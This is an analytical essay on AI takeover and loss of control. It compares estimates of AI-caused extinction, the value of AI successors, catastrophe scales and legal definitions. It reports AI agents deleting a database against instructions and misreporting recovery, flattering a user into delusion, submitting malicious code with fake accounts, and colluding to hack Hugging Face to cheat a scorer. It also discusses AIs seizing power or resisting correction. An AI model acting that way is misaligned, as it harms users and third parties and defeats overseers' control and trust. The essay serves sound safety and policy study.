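Humanity could also lose control by giving it away. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it should eventually do so, because AIs could become wiser, kinder and faster at making decisions than any human government. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden motives, held stable preferences and would revise their values in response to good arguments. The AIs would also have to prove themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a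 company. Bentham's Bulldog compares the handover to voters giving power to elected representatives. But voters can dismiss a government at the next election, and people might have no way to dismiss the AIs. If they had none, the handover would end human control as completely as a takeover, though whether it was a catastrophe would depend on what the AIs did next.

AIs would have ways to make their control last that human dictators lack. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload earlier versions to check that their goals have not changed. Still, an AI might seize power before it was strong enough to keep it. If people had a 60% chance of regaining control with their prospects intact, and the future would be worthless if they failed, the takeover would not be existential even with the threshold α at 50%.

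### Would the AIs kill everyone?

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence truly indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn plants and animals for energy even though the sun holds far more, because it could take both. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and killing them would be easier than guarding against every future attempt. Soares compares us to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around.

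Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, replied in a comment that an AI probably wouldn't be completely indifferent. He guessed that killing humanity would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach, mostly by letting it expand about a month sooner. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would spend more than that on preserving the environment or on not killing strangers. An AI with even a tiny preference for our survival might therefore let us live.

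Christiano nevertheless put the chance of billions of deaths at around 50%, mainly for other reasons. AIs at war with one another might grab resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide who won. A relatively weak AI might have to kill people to secure its position. An AI might also have a goal that conflicts with people's survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

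Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would leave little time for such wars. He also thinks that making an AI care about us slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared about "something kinda like humans" might replace us with a version it preferred, which Soares would count as killing us. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice and might not leave humanity a respectable share of the future.

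Greenblatt turns the disagreement into numbers. He thinks it about 85% likely that AIs in control would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect a reward from others who care, such as aliens they meet later. But he sees about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, perhaps because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or simply never got round to acting on it. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to save people from the AIs' industrial growth is then

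0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

After some further adjustments, including one for AIs that care about people a good deal more, Greenblatt puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at 25%, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. Violence during the takeover and AIs that actively want to kill people bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway. The expected death toll is therefore

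0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

of everyone alive. Greenblatt's definition of death is broad. It covers an AI that rewires people's brains against their will so thoroughly that they effectively become somebody else.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% and keeping the 20% lowers the chance that a slight motive saves people from 68% to 12%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from one number, which nobody knows how to measure. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. The notes are most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and they give little support for certainty that everybody would die or that most people would live.

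An expected death toll of 51% could mean that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, or that it would be about equally likely to kill nearly everyone or hardly anyone. The second case is plausible because people would fight back against an AI that was killing billions of them, and an AI strong enough to win that fight could probably kill the survivors too.

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical worldviews, moderate disagreements about these figures shouldn't change what anyone does. A takeover that killed nobody would still leave humanity powerless and would probably make the future much worse. Christiano likewise regards the risk of billions of deaths as unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. But another commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

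### What a future run by AIs could be worth

In 2018 Christiano discussed which AIs would be "good successors" even if they were not aligned with us. He would call an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor has to produce a future worth more than 90.

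Christiano disagrees with people who think we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. He says AIs might resemble corporations more than children. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the galaxy pursuing something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would have any value. He also separates whether an AI deserves kindness from whether it would do good. An AI that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment, but it might still fill the universe with worthless things. Conversely, the AI in Greaves's footnote feels nothing but creates beings with good lives.

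Yet Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. For example, if a civilisation much like ours had evolved inside a computer simulation, small differences between its history and ours probably wouldn't make its future worthless. He guessed that the moral value of unaligned AIs themselves might recover about 25% of the expected value that humanity would lose by building them, but said that further thought could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. Recovering 25% would reduce a loss of 100 points to 75, which makes the takeover existential at α = 50% but not at α = 90%. If 60% were recovered, it would not be existential at either threshold.

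*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a reply to Christiano, argues that people expect too little from unaligned AIs because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Its evidence includes a Twitter poll, which doesn't show much, but the question of how much moral value unaligned AIs would create remains. Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, regardless of who enjoys it. A vast population of AIs living modestly could in principle have more welfare than a small population of rich humans. The usual answer is that ordinary consumption by either group would produce little welfare compared with resources deliberately used to create good lives. If so, the comparison depends mostly on how much humans and AIs would each devote to doing good.

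In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they hold "broad cosmopolitan values" and expect AIs not to fulfil them. Their pessimism therefore doesn't rest on a preference for humans, and their dispute with the optimists is largely a factual one about what kind of goals AIs would have.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) suggests that an AI that seized power might still have fairly good values. Developers reward AIs for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. A takeover would be evidence that the training had failed, but it might have failed only to make the AI accept correction. For example, an AI might seize power because it sincerely wanted to help people and thought it could do so better without their interference.

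The same research note also identifies a problem with this optimism, which is that developers may do most of their future training on automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness. An AI trained this way might want to make constant progress and avoid unnecessary work, and these drives could lead it to use the future for something people would find nearly worthless. According to the note, AIs with some training in kindness would probably waste large parts of the future but still create a lot of value. The note also tentatively suggests that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group, who might be vengeful or sadistic.

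The comparison also depends on how well humanity would have used the future. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that if humans kept control without seriously trying to work out what is good, the future would have less than 10% of the value of a reasonable compromise between moral theories, which would itself have less than 10% of the value of the best future. If the best future is worth 100 and the human one 1, takeover by an AI with a 2% chance of producing the best future, and otherwise nothing of value, would have an expected value of 2, double that of the human future.

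The calculation leaves out what humanity could do if it stayed in control. People could test AIs for wisdom and hand over power later, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends, whereas a misaligned AI that seized power would have passed no such test. The chance of a good handover should count towards the value of staying in control. Christiano similarly argues for alignment even if an unaligned AI would probably be a good successor, because an aligned one would let people think for longer and still choose that successor afterwards. So even someone who hopes that AIs will one day inherit the universe has a strong reason to prevent a takeover now.

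### Outcomes worse than extinction

A takeover could also make the future worse than an empty universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Suppose this will happen unless people build a machine that may painlessly end civilisation first. If the machine fails, there will be ten times as many victims. If that makes the outcome ten times as bad, people should build the machine only if its chance of failure is below 10%, because at 10% the expected badness is the same with or without the machine.

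An indifferent superintelligence could cause suffering on this scale. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and the AI might give its worker programs something similar if that made them more efficient. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, or how complex it would have to be. Deliberate cruelty seems less likely. Forethought argues that humans are more prone to sadism and revenge than AIs would be. Greenblatt thinks AIs might hurt people to threaten someone who cared about them, but he considers any active motive to harm humans unlikely.

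The definition of existential catastrophe includes futures worse than extinction but doesn't separate them from extinction. If the future is now worth 100 and extinction 0, a future of vast suffering might be worth −500. The loss would then be 600, six times the loss from extinction. This difference affects what people should try to prevent. An AI trained only to keep the human species alive would make extinction less likely, but it might keep people alive in a condition they would consider worse than death.

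### How moral views classify a takeover

On an impartial view, equal welfare counts equally whether humans or other beings enjoy it, so what matters is how good the AI-run future is. Other views give humanity's own survival special weight. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and our hopes for our grandchildren. Adams thinks continuity matters to this project, just as it matters to a single life. Bostrom also mentions a possible duty to preserve what our ancestors passed down to us, so as not to be "the failing link in the chain of generations". If happy AIs killed everyone, they might continue our science, but they would end our hopes for our grandchildren.

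But the line between humanity and its successors may not be sharp. *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) suggests that a superintelligent AI might itself be humanity, or at least preserve much of what is worth keeping about it. Someone who accepts this could share Adams's loyalty to the human project and still welcome artificial heirs. It would be harder to regard AIs as heirs if they had taken power by killing humans.

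People may also value self-government for its own sake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has largely set its own goals throughout history, and warns that an ideology that favours giving this up could gain support. It cites "AI successionists", who are open to AIs replacing us, and Way of the Future, a religion founded in 2015 around the worship of an AI god. If self-government matters enough, even a kind and competent AI ruler could cause an existential catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule might deprive a far larger number of digital minds of a say, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of nearby resources. This would preserve some self-government, but only for as long as the AIs respected the arrangement.

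On the simplest person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, and the happiness of people who would never exist counts for little or nothing. Most of the loss in an extinction is therefore the deaths of people now alive. The table applies the three kinds of view to four takeovers.

| What the AIs do | Impartial view | Special weight for humanity | Person-affecting view |
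|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people alive in comfort and waste the rest of the future | Existential | Existential if self-government matters enough; less clear if only survival does | Probably not existential, unless people lose the chance of far longer lives |
| Kill everyone and flourish themselves | Not existential if the AIs' future is about as good as ours would have been | Existential, unless the AIs count as humanity's heirs | Existential |
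| Kill everyone, feel nothing, and create other beings with good lives | Not existential on the same condition | Existential | Existential |
| Kill everyone and fill the future with suffering | Existential, and worse than extinction | Existential, and worse than extinction | Existential; worse than extinction if the suffering of new beings counts |

A person-affecting view makes many of these outcomes existential, even though it treats extinction as a much smaller loss than total utilitarianism does. This is because the outcomes are measured against extinction, and if only people now alive count, a takeover that kills them all is exactly as great a loss as extinction.

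Estimates of the death toll therefore matter much more on a person-affecting view. If deaths fall evenly across ages and survivors live as well as they otherwise would have, Greenblatt's expected toll of 51% is a loss of about 51 points out of 100. That is just above the threshold for an existential catastrophe at α = 50% and well below it at α = 90%. His critic's lower estimate of how likely AIs are to care would raise the loss to nearly 90 points. On an impartial view, these deaths are a terrible harm but a small part of the total if the future could contain trillions of lives.

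A peaceful takeover could still be an existential catastrophe on a person-affecting view if people now alive could otherwise have lived for an extremely long time. Bostrom points out that with mature technology, people could repair their bodies indefinitely or live as software, and how much life each person could have would depend on the resources they controlled. Someone who might have lived for a million years would lose almost all of that life if they instead lived for eighty comfortable years in the AIs' care.

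## Grading failures that fall short of existential catastrophe

Greaves's condition puts the deleted PocketOS database and the four thousand deaths at the pesticide plant in the same category, since neither is existential. Regulators need a separate scale for these lesser failures to decide which to investigate and how much to spend on preventing them. Researchers and legislators have proposed scales that variously measure how much of what people value an AI destroys, how hard it is to stop, how much financial damage it causes, or how many people it kills.

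### How much an AI undoes

An AI agent can disappoint its designer without doing any harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, separate disappointment from harm, and small harms from catastrophes, using the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment. The environment moves through a sequence of states, called a trajectory. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the designer likes it, and the value of the whole trajectory is

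r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, and the discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's performance, V, is the expected value of the trajectory that follows if people deploy it. The expectation covers everything the designer is unsure about, including the designer's own preferences, which nobody has time to write out in full.

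Researchers often compare V with the best value any agent could achieve. Suppose a city is worth 100 to its inhabitants, and an AI planner leaves it 50 points below the best achievable value. If the best is 200, the planner has raised the city's value to 150, but if the best is 120, the planner has lowered it to 70. We therefore can't tell from the shortfall alone whether the planner did any harm.

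The worst possible value is also a poor reference point, because it represents what a capable and malicious agent would achieve. Alignment researchers worry more about an AI that causes a disaster as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, much as people who cut down a rainforest harm its animals without meaning to. If a malicious planner could reduce the city's value from 100 to −900, a planner that razed the city and left a value of 0 would have gone only a tenth of the way to the worst case, which would make the loss of an entire city look minor.

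Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value, B, is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and life goes on from its present state. Any performance below B is harmful, but that includes a robot that accidentally knocks over a vase, which is hardly a catastrophe. To measure the degree of harm they add the orthogonal value, O, which is the expected value of a trajectory unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, this trajectory is statistically independent of the reward function and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

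V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

Rearranging gives B − V ≥ η × (B − O), so the agent's damage must be at least a fraction η of the gap between the two reference points. If the city has a baseline of 100 and an orthogonal value of 0, razing it is catastrophic to degree 1, and destroying half its value is catastrophic to degree 0.5. Breaking a vase worth a thousandth of a point is catastrophic to degree 0.00001.

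The formula has the same structure as Greaves's condition, with the baseline in place of the future's present expected value, the orthogonal value in place of extinction, and η in place of the threshold α.

Marklund and colleagues use an example they can calculate exactly, a grid of 48 by 48 squares that wraps around at the edges. The state is a position on the grid. One randomly chosen square is the designer's favourite, and another is the designer's least favourite. The reward is close to 1 near the favourite, close to −1 near the least favourite, and close to 0 far from both. A square picked without knowing where these two are is equally likely to be near either, so its expected reward is 0. Any trajectory unrelated to the designer's preferences is therefore worth 0 on average, which is the orthogonal value.

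The baseline is higher because people's past efforts have brought the position fairly near the favourite square. The expected reward at the current position is about 0.41 per step. With γ = 0.9, the weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to 10, so staying there forever would be worth about 4.1. Without the agent, people would keep improving the position, which at each step has an 80% chance of moving one square closer to the favourite and otherwise stays where it is. This adds about 3.7, for a baseline of 7.8. The degree of catastrophe is the share of this baseline that the agent loses.

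| Expected value with the agent | Loss compared with the baseline | Degree of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | None | None; the agent helps |
| 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 7.8 | 1 |

Because a bad route across a grid is not a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues also discuss Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A player has spent a long time building a city and is considering using an AI to help. The game world has a billion cells and 440 types of block. A program of 12 symbols can describe a random arrangement of blocks, and another short program can fill every cell with air. Neither world contains the city, because describing buildings and parks that the player likes would almost certainly take more than 12 symbols. For the same reason, neither contains what the player would hate most, which for someone with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders.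 The orthogonal value therefore corresponds to losing everything the player has built, but it is still far better than the worst case. The argument is informal, and one could invent a contrived programming language in which the ideal city had the shortest description.

A more practical difficulty is that the definition grades the decision to deploy an agent, not what happens afterwards, and averaging can hide a disaster. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of raising the city's value from 100 to 120 and a 10% chance of razing it. Its expected performance is

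0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 0 = 108.

Deploying the agent isn't catastrophic to any degree, because its expected value of 108 is above the baseline, even though one such deployment in ten would destroy the city. To grade the destruction itself, we have to use the expected value given that the city is destroyed, as Greaves does.

A high degree also doesn't make a failure existential. An AI that wrecks the Minecraft city reaches degree 1 without affecting anything outside the game. Even if the environment is the whole world, discounting can hide an existential catastrophe. With one step per year and γ = 0.9, everything after the first fifty years contributes only about 0.5% of the value of a steady future, so an AI certain to end civilisation in year fifty-one would barely raise its degree by doing so. Choosing a γ very close to 1 would largely fix this. Nothing fixes the formula if the baseline is below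 the orthogonal value, and Greaves's condition has the same problem for people who think the future is worse than extinction.

### Severity and persistence

Nobody can calculate the orthogonal value of the real world, and policymakers need something they can estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) sorts failures by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a failure harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun, which means stopping both the AI from doing more damage and any harmful process it has already set off. The paper compares interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, as opposed to standing the fallen ones up again.

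A harm can therefore be irreversible without being persistent. If Railway had failed to recover PocketOS's data, the loss would have been permanent, but the deletion took nine seconds, after which there was nothing left to interrupt.

The team searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages explaining in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. It found 40 scenarios that counted as loss of control under at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate an economic cost, using existing estimates for half and its own rough calculations for the rest. Four of the 12 describe human extinction. The other eight are two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one each of war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The team plotted all 12 on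 a graph and divided it into three bands.

| Band | What it covers | Estimated cost | Scenarios plotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, which people can contain fairly easily | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Above $1.4 billion but short of existential catastrophe | 8 |
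| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm, such as extinction | $550 trillion, the top of the scale | 4 |

The lower threshold comes from a 2011 US Department of Homeland Security assessment of what makes an event nationally significant. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. But the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues used the highest figure available. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to a power grid, they would call it a deviation, whereas the Department would have considered a hacker's attack of the same size nationally significant.

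The graph has one axis for severity and one for persistence, but the team used the same cost estimate for both because it found persistence too hard to price separately. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. If each of the four thousand deaths at the pesticide plant counts as a loss of $10 million, the disaster costs $40 billion and scores about 72 out of 100 for severity. It gets the same score for persistence, although engineers cut the AI off before dawn. An AI that hid copies of itself on thousands of computers and used them only to send spam would get a low score for both, even though it would be highly persistent.

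The scores themselves need care, because the scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion).

The $1.4 billion line for a national disaster scores 62, and a loss of about $23 million scores 50. Someone who glanced at the graph might think a national disaster was more than half as bad as extinction, but the estimated cost of extinction is about 390,000 times greater.

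Even that comparison overstates the relative size of the lesser disaster, because $550 trillion is only about five years of the world's economic output, which can't be what most people mean by the value of humanity's entire future. Stix and colleagues say that they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe and that their upper boundary is illustrative. Their boundary also differs from the one Greaves's condition would set, so "bounded" doesn't mean the same as "non-existential". For example, a collapse with a 40% chance of recovery is existential at α = 50%, but it isn't a strict loss of control, since people might still recover.

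The team leaves out disempowerment, including gradual disempowerment, because it is too uncertain for their method. This is a large omission. AIs that took power peacefully and kept everyone in comfort might increase economic output, so a scale based on money would record no harm even if people had permanently lost any say over their future.

Because no concrete scenario fell below the $1.4 billion line, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover smaller events, including those that AI systems cause today. But they chose works that discuss the implications of future AI progress, and writers on that subject have little reason to describe a deleted database in detail. The lack of smaller scenarios shows how those writers use the phrase, not that small failures have different causes from large ones. Stix and colleagues themselves suggest that some deviations may be early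 warnings.

### Rival definitions of loss of control

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. In the passage Stix and colleagues quote, the risk comes from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not require the loss to be lasting or hard to reverse.

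The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a narrower definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

In 2025 Replit's coding agent wiped a production database, although its user had told it not to change anything. The incident fits the Code's wording because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but it doesn't fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s because the user could easily regain control afterwards.

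Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and deleting one database meets neither condition. They are probably right, but the literal wording still matters to a company lawyer deciding what to assess. The Code could remove the doubt by specifying how severe or persistent a loss has to be.

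The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, required "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording changes which cases count. Suppose an AI spreads through a country's power grid, and engineers know they can remove it by shutting the grid down for two weeks. They have a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control, so this is a loss of control under the 2026 wording and arguably not under the old one. Now suppose engineers have no idea how to stop a runaway system until one of them finds a simple software fix the next morning. The older wording fits this case better, because there was no clear path for one night, even though regaining control turned out to be easy.

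*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the phrase about a clear path and states that people can also lose control by passively giving it up, without any AI working against them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* goes further and argues that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI systems might disrupt communications and supply chains so badly that no government could carry out its decisions, while the AIs governed nothing. The paper also observes that most work on the subject never defines control, which makes it hard to tell when somebody has lost it.

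Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 definition but separates its two halves because they call for different preparations. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need plans to contain the AI, for instance by shutting down data centres or networks, and remove it before switching anything back on. If regaining control would be impossible, such plans are useless, and the only remedy is to prevent the situation by making infrastructure more robust beforehand. Gruetzemacher also notes that permanent loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, though it would probably lead to a worse future than people could have had.

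### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators have based their main thresholds on casualties and financial damage. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It covers the most advanced AI models, or "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

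The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

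Companies' own safety frameworks instead use thresholds based on what a model can do, not how many people it has hurt. SB 53 requires every large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stix and colleagues mention, for example, that Google DeepMind has committed to assessing whether its models could "undermine human control". The law lets each company choose its thresholds, but not redefine catastrophic risk. A framework designed only to prevent disasters with thousands of deaths would miss much of what the law covers.

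| Where the threshold comes from | Status in December 2026 | What counts as catastrophic | How far below extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | About one person in 160 million, or one 550,000th of $550 trillion |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | The same | The same |
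| Companies' own frameworks | Compulsory for large developers in California | Each company chooses its own capability thresholds; SB 53 prescribes none | Depends on the company, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still applies |

The word "catastrophic" therefore covers a very wide range. A bus crash can kill or injure 50 people, which Bostrom would have called a local harm. States have good reasons to prevent accidents of this size, so the wide range isn't a fault in the laws. But a company could meet every legal duty concerning "catastrophic risk" and say very little about existential risk, so readers of its reports should check which of the two it has assessed.

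The threshold for reporting an incident is lower still. Under both laws, a "critical safety incident" includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so a single injury is enough. Neither law defines "loss of control", so whether an incident must be reported could depend on which definition is used. Suppose a hospital's AI agent changes a patient's dose after a doctor has told it not to, and the patient falls ill before a nurse corrects the dose ten minutes later. Under the literal wording of the EU's Code, the hospital lost control of the agent, and the developer would have to report the incident. Under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report*, the incident would not count as a loss of control, because the nurse quickly regained control.

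Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Both laws shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough to count as a "serious incident", according to Sidhu and colleagues. The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

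### A trial of escalation criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases, taking account of regulation as it stood in April 2026. The assessor works through the criteria in sequence, asking, for example, whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, and whether it crosses borders. The result is a decision to escalate the incident, send an alert so that countries can share information, or discard the incident.

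| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; deliberate contamination of chatbots' training data with propaganda |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting, which falls outside existing rules; a company's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

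The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI played an identifiable part, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less reliably for harm that accumulates. The image generator in the deepfake case produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak. A single image might count as moderate harm, and nobody could identify which one had pushed the total over a threshold. The assessors could escalate the case only because one criterion let them group incidents with a shared cause and judge them together.

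Even then the result depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any single category. Each was moderately bad in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine these harms. The assessors evidently thought both cases serious enough to escalate, but someone who applied the scale mechanically might have discarded them.

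SB 53 has no rule for grouping incidents. Suppose a frontier model evades its users' control in the same way at 60 hospitals, and one patient dies at each. The total is above 50, but the law refers to "a single incident", and a developer could argue that there were 60. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. European rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause, and AI laws could do the same.

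Grouping helps less when a harm has no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because this is constant and widespread, a test based on severity and spread would either always raise the alarm or never raise it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain level of fraud losses and act when losses exceed it. Regulators would likewise watch for abnormal changes in how common or serious an AI harm is. This approach would miss a harm that was already terrible but stayed constant, so regulators would also need fixed limits. They can't define abnormal changes or set fixed limits until companies measure these harms in the same way.

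The trial was small, and other assessors might have judged the cases differently. The researchers tested only their own criteria, and they infer the weaknesses of those in existing laws from the legal texts. Most of the ten cases involve people misusing AI, and the researchers list only one, the coding agent that attacked the software maintainer, under loss of control. The trial therefore gives little direct evidence about how well such criteria would detect alignment failures.

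Their criticism of laws that wait for harm is more relevant to alignment. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, counts even if nobody is hurt. But if a model escaped through an unsecured server without deceiving or hurting anyone, the escape might not be reportable, even though its developers could no longer shut it down. Gomez and colleagues would escalate such an escape immediately, just as countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox without waiting for deaths.

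## Recorded alignment failures and what they are evidence for

None of the alignment failures that researchers have documented in detail has significantly affected humanity's long-term prospects. People who worry about existential catastrophe study them anyway, because a small failure and a very large one might have the same cause.

### Four documented failures

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped the live database of a user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, against instructions. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. He tried the restore function anyway and recovered it, and he described the episode in public posts at the time. Replit apologised and began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on.

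A chatbot can harm someone through conversation alone. In August 2025 the New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks that May talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The chatbot praised his amateur ideas about numbers until he believed he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened internet security, and he began warning government agencies. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after he described it to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was very unlikely to be true.

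The third failure happened in July 2026, during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked AI agents to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most severe case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but the code could otherwise have reached everyone who installed the software.

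The Institute discovered this after its security team saw data leaving a test system on July 28. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that staff then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Institute has found no resulting harm.

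The largest of the four failures began on July 8, 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat. They had already worked out the answers within hours, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them.

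OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents obtained login credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's staff did not stop the attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20. By then, agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI then halted the tests, and by July 25 had stopped all use of the research model.

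| Failure | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's deleted database | Low; one customer temporarily lost data | Very low; there was nothing left to interrupt once the data had gone |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Serious for one man; greater in total if many users have similar experiences | Moderate; it lasted three weeks because its victim had no wish to stop |
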